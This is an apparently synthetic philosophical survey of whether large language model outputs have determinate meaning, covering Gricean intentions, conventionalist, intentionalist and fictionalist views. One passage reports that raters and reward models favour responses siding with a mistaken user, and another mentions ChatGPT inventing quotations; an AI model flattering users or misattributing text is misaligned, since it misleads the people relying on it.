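# Whether language model outputs have determinate meaning, and whether communicative dispositions can supply it

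## What it is for a text to have determinate content

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Philosophers of language disagree about whether the sentences these models produce have a definite meaning and, if so, where it comes from. The difficulty is clearest in sentences that allow more than one reading. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) imagine a model that writes a paragraph about a woman retiring as chief executive of a company and ends it with "She left the company in a strong position."

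The sentence could mean that the company was doing well when she left (the company reading) or that her own prospects were good when she left (the executive reading). The verb works differently in the two readings, as it does in "she left the door open" and "she left the party in a good mood". One reading can be true while the other is false. If the company was weeks from insolvency and she left with a large payout and two offers of a board seat, only the executive reading is true. Millière and Buckner stipulate that nothing earlier in the paragraph settles which reading is meant.

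A text has determinate content if there is a fact about which of its candidate readings is correct. If a journalist wrote an ambiguous sentence, an editor could ask her what she meant, and most people would take her answer to report something that was already true when she wrote it. Millière and Buckner ask whether any such fact exists for a language model, and they suspect that the question rests on a mistake, since a model arguably does not intend to communicate anything.

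### Standing meaning, occasion content and speaker meaning

Standing meaning is what an expression means in a language, regardless of the occasion. In English, the standing meaning of the retirement sentence permits both readings and leaves open who "she" is, which company is in question, and how well a company has to be doing to count as strong. Occasion content is what the sentence expresses on a particular use, once something has resolved the ambiguity and fixed the context-dependent words. Speaker meaning is what the producer of the sentence intends to get across by it.

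Occasion content and speaker meaning can differ even when communication succeeds. A journalist who writes the sentence with the company reading in mind might also want her readers to gather that the successor will have nobody else to blame. That hint is part of her speaker meaning, but the occasion content is still only that the company was doing well when its chief executive left. This scheme derives from the philosopher Paul Grice, whose work shapes most of this debate. In *Paul Grice and the Philosophy of Language*, Neale credits him with distinguishing what a sentence means, what somebody said with it on an occasion, and what that person meant.

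It is hard to deny that the model's sentence has a standing meaning, since anyone who knows English can list its two readings without knowing who or what produced it. Millière and Buckner treat it as hardly controversial that model outputs are conventionally meaningful, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that the outputs lack even conventional meaning without the right intentions behind them. Occasion content is harder to establish, because something has to determine which reading applies, and in the journalist's case the obvious candidate is her intention. If the model has no intentions at all, its sentence by definition has no speaker meaning.

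A sentence might have occasion content even if its producer meant nothing by it. Stone and Stojnić (2026) rely on this in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. They ask whether the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" expresses a true proposition when the chatbot Claude outputs it, and they set aside whether Claude means anything by it. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) similarly narrows the matter to whether the text a model generates is an instance of meaningful language use, which he calls the meaningful usage question. He borrows Hilary Putnam's case of an ant whose track on a beach happens to have the shape of "Nero played while Rome burned". The ant has not used that sentence, and neither has a parrot that has learned to reproduce its sound. Grindrod asks whether language models are like the ant and the parrot or like us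 in this respect, and he sets aside whether they are intelligent, are conscious or perform speech acts.

An answer needs a metasemantics, a theory of what gives an expression or a state its meaning. Grindrod distinguishes theories of how mental states get their content from theories of how words get theirs, and he thinks a system could use words meaningfully without having contentful mental states. But even if the model does use words meaningfully, that wouldn't settle what the retirement sentence means, because the model might be using English words with their English meanings in a sentence that has two readings in English.

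### What a communicative intention is

Much of the debate concerns one kind of intention, which Grice (1957) identified in *Meaning* by correcting a simple proposal. On that proposal, to mean something by an utterance is to produce it intending to give somebody a belief. This wrongly implies that a man who leaves B's handkerchief near a murder scene, so that the detective will suspect B, means by it that B is the murderer. Grice adds that one must also intend the audience to recognise the intention, but this is still not enough. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and to recognise that he wants this, but he has shown her that John is dead rather than told her.

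Telling requires that the audience's recognition of the speaker's intention help produce the intended effect. Grice compares showing Mr X a photograph of his wife with another man to drawing him a picture of the same scene. The photograph would rouse Mr X's suspicions even if he had come across it by accident. The drawing will do so only if he takes it as an attempt to inform him, and not as a doodle. So a communicative intention is an intention to affect an audience's mind through the audience's recognition of that intention. The journalist has one if she intends her readers to believe that the company was doing well, and to believe it partly because they recognise that she wants them to.

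Grice also requires that the audience's recognition of the speaker's intention give it a reason for its response, and not merely cause the response. If someone involuntarily blushed whenever he recognised a special grunt as a request to blush, that would not make the grunt mean anything. Grice does not require speakers to consciously plan each sentence before they say it, so even if a language model did nothing like this, that would not show that it lacks communicative intentions.

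Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, warns against inferring broader claims from "models lack communicative intentions". An ordinary goal, such as finishing a paper tonight, is not a communicative intention. Intentionality, the philosophers' word for being about something, is different from both, since a map is about a territory but has no goals or intentions. Leighton adds that the people who build, prompt and deploy a model have intentions too. If a press officer pastes the retirement sentence into an announcement with the company reading in mind, her intention may well settle what the announcement expresses. It does not obviously settle what the sentence expressed when the model produced it.

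### Missing meaning, missing selection and missing evidence

People who say that a model's sentence has no definite meaning may be making any of three claims. The first is that the output has no meaning at all and the two readings exist only in the minds of its readers, as with the ant's track. The second is that the output is an English sentence with two candidate readings and nothing determines which is correct. The third is that one reading is correct but we cannot find out which.

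A reader who has only the paragraph cannot tell whether it has no single correct reading or has one that she lacks the evidence to identify. An observer who knew everything relevant could tell: the history of each word, the model's training texts, the conversation so far, every number inside the network as it produced the sentence, and everything the model would have output in reply to any further question. If this observer could name the correct reading, ordinary readers merely lack evidence, which philosophers call underdetermination by evidence. If the observer could not, because there is no correct reading, the content is indeterminate.

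Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a case in which a speaker's words have determinate content that even she cannot identify. Sita overhears somebody remark that a bat is stuck in the window and does not know whether it is the animal or the sporting kind. Later she reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." On their account, her report has a definite content because the intention of the person she overheard settles it. They contrast this with a model that outputs "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. They hold that if no intention lies behind the words, there is no fact about what the output expresses, and so nothing for anybody to be ignorant of. Stone and Stojnić likewise insist on separating the question of which word a person produced from the question of how a hearer can tell.

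Hattiangadi and Schoubye then conclude that, since nothing settles who wore whose glasses, the output is strictly speaking meaningless. This conclusion needs the further premise that a sentence with no single content on an occasion has no content at all on that occasion. But both readings of the retirement sentence imply that the chief executive has gone, so one could hold that the output conveys this much and is indeterminate beyond it. Leighton separates the charge that models are not speakers from the charge that their outputs have no content. He points out that inscriptions and diagrams have no intentions either, yet people assess them for correctness all the time.

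### How a model produces text

Software first splits a model's input text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. Millière and Buckner report that GPT-4's tokeniser splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary from the sequence of tokens so far, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. After "The cat is on the", "mat" should be one of the more likely tokens. The program then draws a token, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the computation. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw may depart from the most likely token. At any temperature above zero, the same prompt can lead to different answers on different runs.

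The probability of a whole sentence, given the preceding text *c*, is therefore a product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i \mid c, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

This calculation gives "She left the company in a strong position" a single probability. The sentence has the same tokens in the same order whether the company or the executive was in the strong position, so the two readings don't get separate probabilities. If anything about the model favours one reading, it must be how the network represents the words internally or what else the model would output. Internal representations might favour one. Grindrod explains that older systems used a fixed list of numbers for each word, while current models use one that varies with the surrounding text, so "bank" gets a different representation near talk of rivers than near talk of loans.

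The probabilities come from training. In pre-training, the network starts with random settings and predicts the next token in passages from a huge collection of text. Small adjustments to the network bring its predictions closer to the tokens that follow. Developers then usually train it further on human preferences. People rank alternative responses, a second program (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings, and its scores guide further adjustments to the network. Millière and Buckner mention that developers can use this stage to encourage a model to ask for clarification when a prompt is ambiguous. Training can therefore shape how a model handles ambiguity, whether or not it also enables the model to mean something by its words.

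A communicative disposition is a tendency to produce, continue, explain, correct or withdraw text in given circumstances. For a language model, the circumstances are the text that precedes, and the strength of the tendency is the probability of getting a continuation of a certain kind. If *K* is the set of continuations of that kind, the strength is

$$D(K \mid c)=\sum_{k\in K}P(k\mid c)$$

If a user asked about the retirement paragraph, "Who was in a strong position, she or the company?", the model might name the company in 97 of 100 sampled answers (the figure is invented). It would then have a strong disposition to explain its sentence as meaning that the company was in a strong position. It might also be disposed to withdraw the sentence if told that the company was insolvent, or to follow it with a remark about healthy sales. The model has these dispositions even if nobody asks, because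 they follow from the network's settings, the preceding text and the temperature. The probabilities are therefore definite, but it is disputed whether they make the content definite too.

Grice had already rejected one theory of meaning based on tendencies. Charles Stevenson had proposed, roughly, that a sign means something if it tends to produce an attitude in its audience and tends to result from that attitude in a speaker, through conditioning that accompanies its use in communication. Grice replied that people tend to put on a tail coat when they think they are going to a dance, and onlookers tend to draw the right conclusion, yet putting on the coat does not mean that one is going to a dance. Ruling out the coat by stressing that signs belong to *communication* would be circular, because it would rely on the notion the theory was supposed to explain. Grice also complained that such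 a theory covers only the standard meaning of a sign, not what somebody means by it on a particular occasion.

That last complaint applies directly to the retirement sentence, because the sentence's general effect on readers is compatible with both readings. It does not immediately rule out communicative dispositions, because these are tendencies relative to a particular stretch of preceding text, which Stevenson's were not. Some theorists who put the speaker's mind at the centre also appeal to dispositions. Stone and Stojnić cite Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which a speaker presupposes something if he is disposed to act, in his linguistic behaviour, as if he took it for granted and assumed that his audience recognised this.

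### Three claims that cannot all be true

Stone and Stojnić reduce the dispute to three claims:

1. Chatbot talk is meaningful.
2. Chatbots must have communicative intentions for their utterances to be meaningful.
3. Chatbots do not have communicative intentions.

Any two of these claims rule out the third, and each has some support. Critics of chatbots rely on the claim that chatbot output is meaningful as much as enthusiasts do. When the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT in 2025 to help her choose among her essays, it attributed quotations to one of them that did not appear in it. Calling that output false assumes that it had content that could be true or false. The Gricean tradition supports the claim that meaning requires intentions. To support the claim that chatbots lack them, Stone and Stojnić point to the reward model, which scores pieces of text but is not guaranteed to consistently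 favour those that convey one particular proposition. It might simply favour the word "yes", and so reward "Yes, it's P" when P is right and "Yes, it's Q" when Q is right, even in reply to a user who had just said he thought it was P.

"Meaningful" has to refer to occasion content here. If it referred only to standing meaning, a sceptic about the retirement sentence could accept that chatbot talk is meaningful and still doubt that anything determines a particular reading.

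Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the claim that chatbot talk is meaningful. Stone and Stojnić hold that the conventions of a public language can give an output its content without communicative intentions. Those who think that outputs inherit their content from human use also reject the demand for such intentions. Steffen Koch, for example, argues that names in model outputs refer to whatever they standardly refer to in the language they came from. Green replies to him in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*. A variant in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* traces the content to the intentions with which people designed the system, and so rejects only the demand that the intentions be the chatbot's own. Another view is that communicative dispositions, rather than intentions, fix content directly.

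One way to argue that chatbots have intentions is through interpretationism, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) associates with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. On this view, to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that makes sense as rational given those beliefs and desires. The model's disposition to answer "the company", and to retract the sentence if the company turns out to be insolvent, would then help make it true that the model intended the company reading. Someone who thinks that dispositions fix content directly can cite the same behaviour without appealing to intentions.

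## The view that outputs without intentions mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the most sweeping answer to the puzzle, which is that chatbot talk has no meaning. Their argument has two premises:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on an occasion only if its producer has communicative intentions and certain other attitudes, such as beliefs about what the words mean.
2. Language models do not have these attitudes.

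If both premises are true, the outputs of language models have no literal meaning, and this applies to "Madrid is the capital of Spain" as much as to the retirement sentence. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Whether they can do so depends largely on how much an "intention" has to involve.

### Sita's bat and other cases

The case for the first premise begins with ambiguity. Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." English has two words that happen to be spelled and pronounced "bat", one for a flying mammal and one for a piece of sporting equipment. If Sita believes an animal is stuck in the window and speaks to convey this, it seems natural to say she has said something about an animal.

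Someone might object that the content of Sita's sentence is whatever a reasonable audience would take it to be. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with a variant of the case. Sita sees something in the window, mistakes it for an animal and says the sentence. It is actually a sports bat, as everyone except Sita can see, so her hearers think she is talking about sporting equipment. If their interpretation fixed the content, Sita would have said something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false.

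They report no survey, but the judgement is hard to resist. It shows that hearers do not settle what "bat" meant, even when their interpretation is the only sensible one, but it leaves open whether only an intention could settle it. Other facts about Sita also favour the animal, such as which of the two words she retrieved from memory and how she would have answered if asked what sort of bat she meant. These facts all agree with her intention, so we can't tell from this case whether the intention or one of the other facts settles the meaning.

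It would be odd for Sita to say flatly that a bat is stuck in the window if she is confident that it is one kind of bat or the other but can't tell which. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that a sincere speaker must have one of the two concepts in mind, unless she is deferring to somebody else's use of the word. They also point out that a sentence can be ambiguous without containing an ambiguous word. "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase" can mean either that Frank used the briefcase as a weapon or that the boy was holding it.

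Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that pronouns raise a similar problem, even if a model, which can't point at anything, can use them only to refer back to something in the text. They point out that people often use pronouns for somebody obvious in the situation without pointing. The restriction would make "he" refer to David in "Sita told David a joke. He laughed uncontrollably", but it wouldn't help with "She was wearing her red glasses", since the sentence before it mentions both Sita and Maya. Most readers will first take Maya to be wearing her own glasses. But if they know that Sita sees distant things reliably only through her red glasses, they will easily take Sita to be wearing them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think only the speaker's intention could plausibly decide between these readings. Stone and Stojnić disagree, because they think that rules of language resolve pronouns.

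Other words, such as "tall", need a standard of comparison. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of Malik, who is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, when the average height for a boy of his age is between 102 and 109 centimetres, a figure they took from ChatGPT. If his babysitter Sita says "Malik is quite tall", what she says is true if she is comparing him with other five-year-olds but false if she is comparing him with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that her intention generally settles which comparison counts, and that a model's use of "tall" is indeterminate unless it is "piggy-backing" on the user's prompt. That exception could be large, since chatbots produce most of their text in reply to somebody.

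Their last example concerns two varieties of English. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English, but in British English it may be about the luggage space of a car. Sita's intention determines which variety she is speaking. But among Canadians in Toronto she can't use the sentence to say something about a car, because she has no reason to think that her hearers could recognise this intention. This is consistent with the verdict on the misheard bat. Her hearers couldn't recognise her intention in that case either, but she had no reason to expect the misunderstanding.

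### From ambiguous words to all words

These cases suggest that when a language allows several readings, something about the speaker determines which one applies. But perhaps some words, such as "mammal", are neither ambiguous nor context-dependent. Hattiangadi and Schoubye recognise that their conclusion about all outputs needs a more general argument.

They start from the observation that a word is only a pattern of sounds or marks, which could mean different things in infinitely many possible languages. Conventions give the marks their standing meanings in an actual language, and these conventions are arbitrary and change over time, as they did for "awful" and "bully". A language is useful for communication only if speakers and hearers interpret what is said in the same way. The speaker's intention determines which conventions apply on a given occasion, as with "boot". So to use any word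 with its conventional meaning, a speaker has to pick out a particular set of conventions. To do this, she needs beliefs about what the word means, an intention to express something with it, and beliefs about how other people, or her own future self, will interpret it.

On this argument, "mammal" depends on intentions just as "boot" does, except that its rival meanings belong to merely possible languages. But British and Canadian conventions both exist, so something has to select one of them when Sita says "boot", whereas no community uses "mammal" for a kind of hat. A community could have done so, which is why English needs a convention for the word, but this doesn't show that each producer of the word has to select that convention. Conventions may well depend on the attitudes of the people who maintain them, but it doesn't follow that each use of a word depends on the attitudes of whoever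 or whatever produced it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that English conventions do not apply to everything that looks like English. If Putnam's ant happened to leave a trail shaped like "A bat is stuck in the window", few people would say that the trail meant anything in English. So something must make the conventions apply to a string of marks, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the producer's attitudes do this. But a causal connection to earlier uses of the words would also distinguish an English speaker from the ant, and a language model has such a connection through its training text. The ant has neither the attitudes nor the connection, so the example doesn't favour one explanation over the other.

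If the general argument fails, the cases still support the more modest conclusion that nothing selects among the readings English allows for a model's sentence. This would affect a great deal of text. Besides pronouns and adjectives like "tall", Hattiangadi and Schoubye list modal verbs, quantifiers, counterfactual conditionals and words of taste among the expressions whose content varies with context. But the sentence would keep its standing meaning in English, which only the general argument would rule out, and whatever its readings have in common could still be true or false.

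### Kaplan and Kripke on words and names

The intentionalist tradition also gives intentions an earlier role, in settling which word somebody has produced. Stone and Stojnić, who reject the tradition, illustrate this role with the sentence "He noticed a weird racket in the closet", where "racket" could be either of two words. The word for the sporting racket came into English through French and Latin from an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the word for a loud noise is a Middle English coinage that imitates a sound. David Kaplan argued in 1990 that it is "a matter of intention", rather than physical resemblance, which word a mark or sound is. On this view, a writer who intends to write the word for the sporting racket succeeds even if she spells it badly, but somebody who etches the letters "racket" without ever having encountered English has not written an English word.

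If Kaplan is right and models have no intentions, their outputs might not contain words. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), who argue that model outputs can refer to things, avoid this problem by using "word" for any string of symbols, whether or not it means anything. They add that one could restate their question as whether models output words in Kaplan's sense.

*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) recounts an example that Herman Cappelen used in 1999 to object to the requirement that meaningful text have an intention behind it. Cappelen finds a piece of text on the ground and uses it to ask people for a quarter. He then learns that nobody wrote the text and that the marks came from an accidental ink spill. He thinks it would be preposterous to conclude that the marks were not English and that he had never used them to ask for money. An intentionalist could answer that he did ask for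 money, because he intended to when he showed people the text. But then the marks meant nothing until he used them, and a chatbot's output would likewise mean nothing until a person adopted it.

Saul Kripke made the related claim that someone who learns a name from another speaker must intend to use it with the same reference as that speaker. In his example, if he hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark, he does not meet this condition. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, stresses that although Kripke sometimes spoke of a causal or historical connection with the bearer of a name, he took care to describe the passing on of reference in terms of intentions.

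The aardvark example supports a weaker claim than Kripke's condition, namely that a new intention can break the name's connection with the emperor. A model that outputs "Napoleon" in a paragraph about Waterloo presumably has no intention of renaming an aardvark. The example leaves open whether keeping the old reference requires a further intention or only the absence of a contrary one. Those who think that outputs inherit their reference from a linguistic community dispute that a further intention is required.

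Stephen Neale and Stephen Schiffer (2020) go further and treat an intention to refer to a particular thing as a kind of Gricean communicative intention. Stone and Stojnić point out that if one combines this with the views of Kaplan and Kripke, nobody could say which words a speaker had produced, if any, let alone what they meant, without identifying her communicative intentions. If the intentions required for speech have to be of this kind, people need quite elaborate intentions to produce a single word.

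### Whether models have the right attitudes

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made an earlier argument against such attitudes in models in 2020. They defined linguistic meaning in terms of communicative intention and argued that a model trained purely on text has access only to the form of language. It has no contact of its own with bats or briefcases, so it can't intend to refer to them or work out what other people intend to refer to. Developers now train many models on images as well as text, so this description no longer fits every model. Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't rely on it. They grant that a person can use the name "Aristotle" competently without any contact with Aristotle. They argue that a speaker needs an intention of her own to settle which reading is correct, unless she is simply passing on somebody else's words.

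Hattiangadi and Schoubye still have to say what an intention to follow linguistic conventions is. Nobody vows to follow the conventions of English before speaking, and a child can speak without having the concept of a convention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore distinguish explicit attitudes from implicit ones. Explicit attitudes are made up of concepts, and people can put them into words. Implicit attitudes store information in a non-conceptual form that people may be unable to express, but they show up in behaviour.

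An implicit belief about a system consists of internal units that correspond to the system's parts and whose properties vary with theirs. Sita's implicit beliefs about English lie in the match between her concepts and the expressions she understands. For example, she has two concepts for "bat", one for each meaning. An implicit intention is a connection between an internal state and behaviour. If the belief that leads Sita to say "A bat is stuck in the window" contains her concept of the animal, she intends to communicate that an animal is stuck there.

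This account of implicit intentions requires less than Grice's did. Sita needs some implicit grasp of how others will interpret her, but she does not have to think explicitly about her audience or intend that her hearers respond *because* they recognise her intention. If a model produced the retirement sentence because of an internal state that represented the company, and not the executive, as being in a strong position, the model would have something close to an implicit intention. On this reading, the second premise is a claim about what goes on inside the network, and evidence about networks could refute it.

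Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to accept this view, one of which concerns tokenisation. A common method, byte pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges sequences that occur often in the training text. On English text it would probably produce "ee" and "ea" but not "aa". Because it merges by frequency, many of its units are neither words nor meaningful parts of words, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that the model loses even the information about which stretches of text have meaning. But people have a similar problem with speech, which has no gaps between words. As Stone and Stojnić note, the same stream of sound can be "I want a racket" or "I want to rack it", and the hearer has to infer which. A network might recover words from tokens by a similar inference, so information missing from the input could be present later in the network's processing.

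Another reason concerns ambiguous words. Each token has one numerical identifier, and the network represents it at the start with one vector, which is a list of numbers, so the vector for "bat" is the same whether the text is about caves or cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that an internal state involving this vector could not settle which kind of bat an output is about.

They are right about the input, but later layers of the network combine this vector with information from the context, so "bank" has a different vector near talk of rivers than near talk of loans. Stone and Stojnić describe how training brings this about for "racket". The model has to predict "tennis" and "serve" near some occurrences of the word and "din" and "banging" near others, so training pushes the vectors for those occurrences in different directions. Such a vector may or may not amount to a concept of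 an animal, but the single vector at the input doesn't show that the model lacks one.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's third reason is that developers train a model from start to finish to predict tokens. They say that any implicit beliefs it has are therefore about statistical relations between tokens, and any implicit intention it has is to predict the missing token. They add that networks of the same type can process protein sequences or brain scans, and that such a network has no way of knowing whether its vectors encode sentences, amino acids or the brain activity of a fish.

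However, the task a network is trained on doesn't settle what the network comes to represent in order to do it. A network that distinguished the two kinds of bat would probably predict the next word of a cricket report better than one that did not. Nerve cells, too, receive only signals from other cells, and nothing in those signals shows whether they began in the eye or the ear, but people still have beliefs about what they see and hear.

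Hattiangadi and Schoubye also contrast how Sita and a model would answer when asked how to get from Jackson Heights, a neighbourhood in Queens, to New York University. Sita has thoughts about the two places, remembers that the F train goes from Roosevelt Avenue to West 4th Street, and answers because she believes this and wants to answer sincerely. The model splits the question into tokens and calculates which token is likely to come next, with no memories of Jackson Heights to consult. But this compares Sita's thoughts with the model's arithmetic, and a description of Sita's nerve impulses wouldn't mention Jackson Heights either.

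Their last reason is random sampling. Sita could word her directions in many ways, all expressing the same proposition. The tokens a model samples from have no such proposition in common, and each draw affects later ones, so the model may give inconsistent answers to the same question. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a temperature of about 0.7 or 0.8 works best in practice.

Inconsistent answers are some evidence that none of them expresses a settled belief. They are weaker evidence of ambiguity, because random sampling selects the words without determining how to interpret them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would presumably still deny that the model had intentions at temperature zero, where the sampling is no longer random.

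Stone and Stojnić also doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions, although they don't think meaning requires them. One worry is that a reward model may not consistently favour any one proposition. They also point out that many philosophers think an intention involves a commitment that a mere goal does not. For example, somebody who intends to take the train to a meeting will normally stop looking at flights, even if a better flight turns up. Training a model to produce high-scoring text may not commit it to any outcome in this way.

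Reward models also reflect the combined preferences of hired raters, not the beliefs of the chatbot's user. Raters often prefer responses that support a mistaken user over ones that disappoint her, so a high score doesn't simply mean that the audience would understand or believe the text. Grice's condition on communicative intentions is even more demanding, and Stone and Stojnić wonder what it could amount to for a reward model. They doubt that newer techniques such as having a model write out its reasoning before it answers help, because they think the same reward model still guides the choice of output.

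A reward model is used mainly in training, though, and a finished chatbot can answer a question without it. The reward model's failure to track propositions is therefore only indirect evidence about the network it helped to train.

These reasons also concern a more demanding kind of intention. Stone and Stojnić argue that models lack full Gricean intentions, whereas Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to show that models lack even implicit ones. If the two-premise argument is about implicit intentions, Sita's cases make the first premise plausible, but the second depends on facts about networks that the argument has not established. If it is about full Gricean intentions, the second premise is easier to defend, but Sita's cases give little support to the first, because nothing in them shows that she needs such a complicated intention to mean the animal.

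### Ersatz meaning

If chatbot outputs mean nothing, it is puzzling that people understand them so easily and learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this through what they call ersatz meaning. If Sita came across the ant's trail, she would automatically read it as a sentence about an animal or about sporting equipment, depending on which concept came to mind. She would in effect be pretending that a competent English speaker had written it, though if pressed she would agree that the trail itself meant nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think people do the same with chatbots. *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* traces a similar image to literary theory, where Knapp and Michaels in 1982 imagined a wave that leaves marks on the shore resembling verses by Wordsworth.

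Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it outputs, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that there is no fact about what "bat" means here. The user takes it to mean the animal because only that reading makes the answer relevant, and because she is more likely to learn something from it than from the obviously false claim that sporting equipment can fly. They propose that readers should choose the interpretation from which they can expect to gain the most true beliefs or knowledge. On their view, someone who chose the sporting reading would not, strictly speaking, have misunderstood the output, because it has no meaning to understand. Since the chatbot has asserted nothing, what the user learns doesn't come from testimony, and they leave open what justifies her in believing it.

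This seems to conflict with what they say about "tall", where they allow that an output might rely on the user's prompt. The question about flying mammals makes it clear that the conversation is about animals. If a prompt can supply the standard of comparison for "tall", it is hard to see why it can't supply the sense of "bat".

Pretence may also explain why people choose one reading over another, but it doesn't explain why the reading they choose is so often true. Someone who read ants' trails as English would learn nothing about the world from them. Chatbots are informative because of how training on human text has shaped their outputs, and someone who thinks the outputs have meaning can argue that this same connection gives them their content.

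On this proposal, two readers could properly interpret the retirement sentence in different ways, and neither would be wrong about what it meant. An investor might learn more from the company reading, and a recruiter thinking of hiring the former chief executive might learn more from the executive reading. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this odd consequence because, on their view, the output has no meaning for either reader to get wrong.

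Gary Ostertag (2023) is more worried about the pretence. In *Meaning by Courtesy*, he responds to Mann and colleagues, who proposed training a model further on the academic writing of a small group of authors so that it could help write papers. They claimed that such models could improve academic prose and help generate ideas. Ostertag replies that, because no agent with communicative intentions produced the text, readers supply any coherence or novelty they find in it. Readers assume that a text was written in good faith and expect its claims to be true and consistent, and he warns that this habit will make them miss falsehoods and inconsistencies in generated text. The warning is sensible but awkward for his view, because a text with no content can't contain a falsehood or contradict itself. He would have to mean that the text is false or inconsistent as readers interpret it.

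In 2025 he takes a more guarded position, concluding that model outputs could in principle refer if models can have referential intentions, or if reference does not require deference to how others use a word. He doubts that either condition holds but does not claim to have ruled them out.

### Chatbots as make-believe

Mallory develops the idea of pretence into a theory that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless but "fictionally meaningful". He bases it on Kendall Walton's account of make-believe, in which something is fictional if participants in a game should imagine it. In many games, real objects called props determine what the participants should imagine. If an actor playing Brutus stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience should imagine a dagger, regardless of what the farmer who grew the banana intended. A text can also serve as a prop. Walton imagines cracks in a rock that happen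 to spell out the beginning of a story about three bears, which people could enjoy while knowing that nobody wrote it.

People can use make-believe to learn about the prop, or about the world through it. If somebody says the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, the listener imagines Italy as a boot and learns where Crotone is. Mallory thinks people use chatbots this way. They imagine a character who answers their questions, and what they are supposed to imagine depends on the text the program produces.

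Mallory offers this as an alternative to the view that people who find meaning in chatbot text are deluded. The standard example of such delusion involves ELIZA, a simple program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s that could play a psychotherapist called DOCTOR. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum wrote that ELIZA could induce delusional thinking in people. Mallory replies that if the secretary had really believed DOCTOR was an intelligent being, she would have had other beliefs and worries to match. She might have thought she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, or worried about switching the machine off at night. He thinks it more likely that she was absorbed in a kind of fiction and didn't want a colleague watching her type about her private life, though he concedes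 that Weizenbaum, unlike him, was there.

Mallory compares learning from a chatbot with using a pocket calculator. A calculator has no intention to communicate, yet people treat the marks on its screen as numerals and as answers to their questions. They can rely on these answers because its outputs systematically match the correct results. How far to trust a chatbot likewise depends on its design and training data, though Mallory does not offer a general theory of this. He does explain how people can report a chatbot's outputs. On his view, "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false because Siri says nothing, but a listener who wants to know when the film starts can set the pretence aside and keep the information about the time.

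The theory doesn't cover everybody. Mallory accepts that people who argue with a social media bot they believe is a person are mistaken rather than playing a game. Other people, such as Stone and Stojnić, know when they are using a chatbot and sincerely believe that its sentences have meaning. They don't seem to be pretending either, so if the outputs are meaningless, their belief is false. Other fictionalists have focused on people's emotional relationships with chatbots. Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, describe a make-believe in which users attribute a life of its own to an artificial agent. Friend and Goffin, in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, consider such proposals alongside the worry that users may become emotionally dependent.

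Mallory's theory would treat the retirement sentence as a line spoken by a fictional character. Within the game, that character has intentions and can mean one thing rather than another. But a fiction can leave some questions about its characters open. If nothing in the chatbot's text indicates whether the company or the executive was in a strong position, there may be no fact in the game about which of them the character meant. If the user asks and the chatbot outputs "the company", then in the game the character has explained what it meant. On Mallory's view, this gives the user more to imagine, but the original sentence remains literally meaningless.

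## The view that public language gives outputs their meaning

Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions but hold that their sentences mean what they ordinarily mean in English. Other defenders of chatbot meaning have proposed new theories of mind or language to cover machines. Stone and Stojnić think the existing facts about human language are enough, because intentions do not fix what people's words mean either. In their view, a sentence gets its content from its words, the conventions for those words and how it connects with the surrounding text. None of this requires a mind, so the theory applies to chatbots unchanged.

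### Which words a chatbot produces

The account starts with what determines which word a speaker has produced. Kaplan held that her intention does, not the look of the marks. Stojnić (2021) replies in *Just Words* that this oversimplifies how people speak.

According to the psychological models she relies on, speaking begins with a thought that the speaker has not yet put into words. A concept in the thought activates an entry in the speaker's mental lexicon, the store of words they know, and the activation spreads to related entries. The concept of a dog activates "dog" and, to some extent, "cat". The speaker selects the most active entry, and later stages supply its grammatical form and its sounds. Somebody who says "fig beet" for "big feet" has selected the right words but misplaced their sounds, while somebody who says "tennis bat" for "tennis racquet" has selected the wrong word. The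 second speaker intended to say "racquet" but said "bat", just as a person can reach for a racquet and accidentally grab a bat.

Stojnić concludes that the selected entry determines which word a speaker produces, whatever she intended. Two people produce the same word if their entries trace back to the same coining through a chain of speakers who learned the word from one another. Ant trails and ink spills therefore contain no words, however closely they resemble English.

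This account also explains why Sita says something false when she mistakes a sports bat for an animal, since she selected the word for the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use this case to support the appeal to intentions, but it supports lexical selection equally well.

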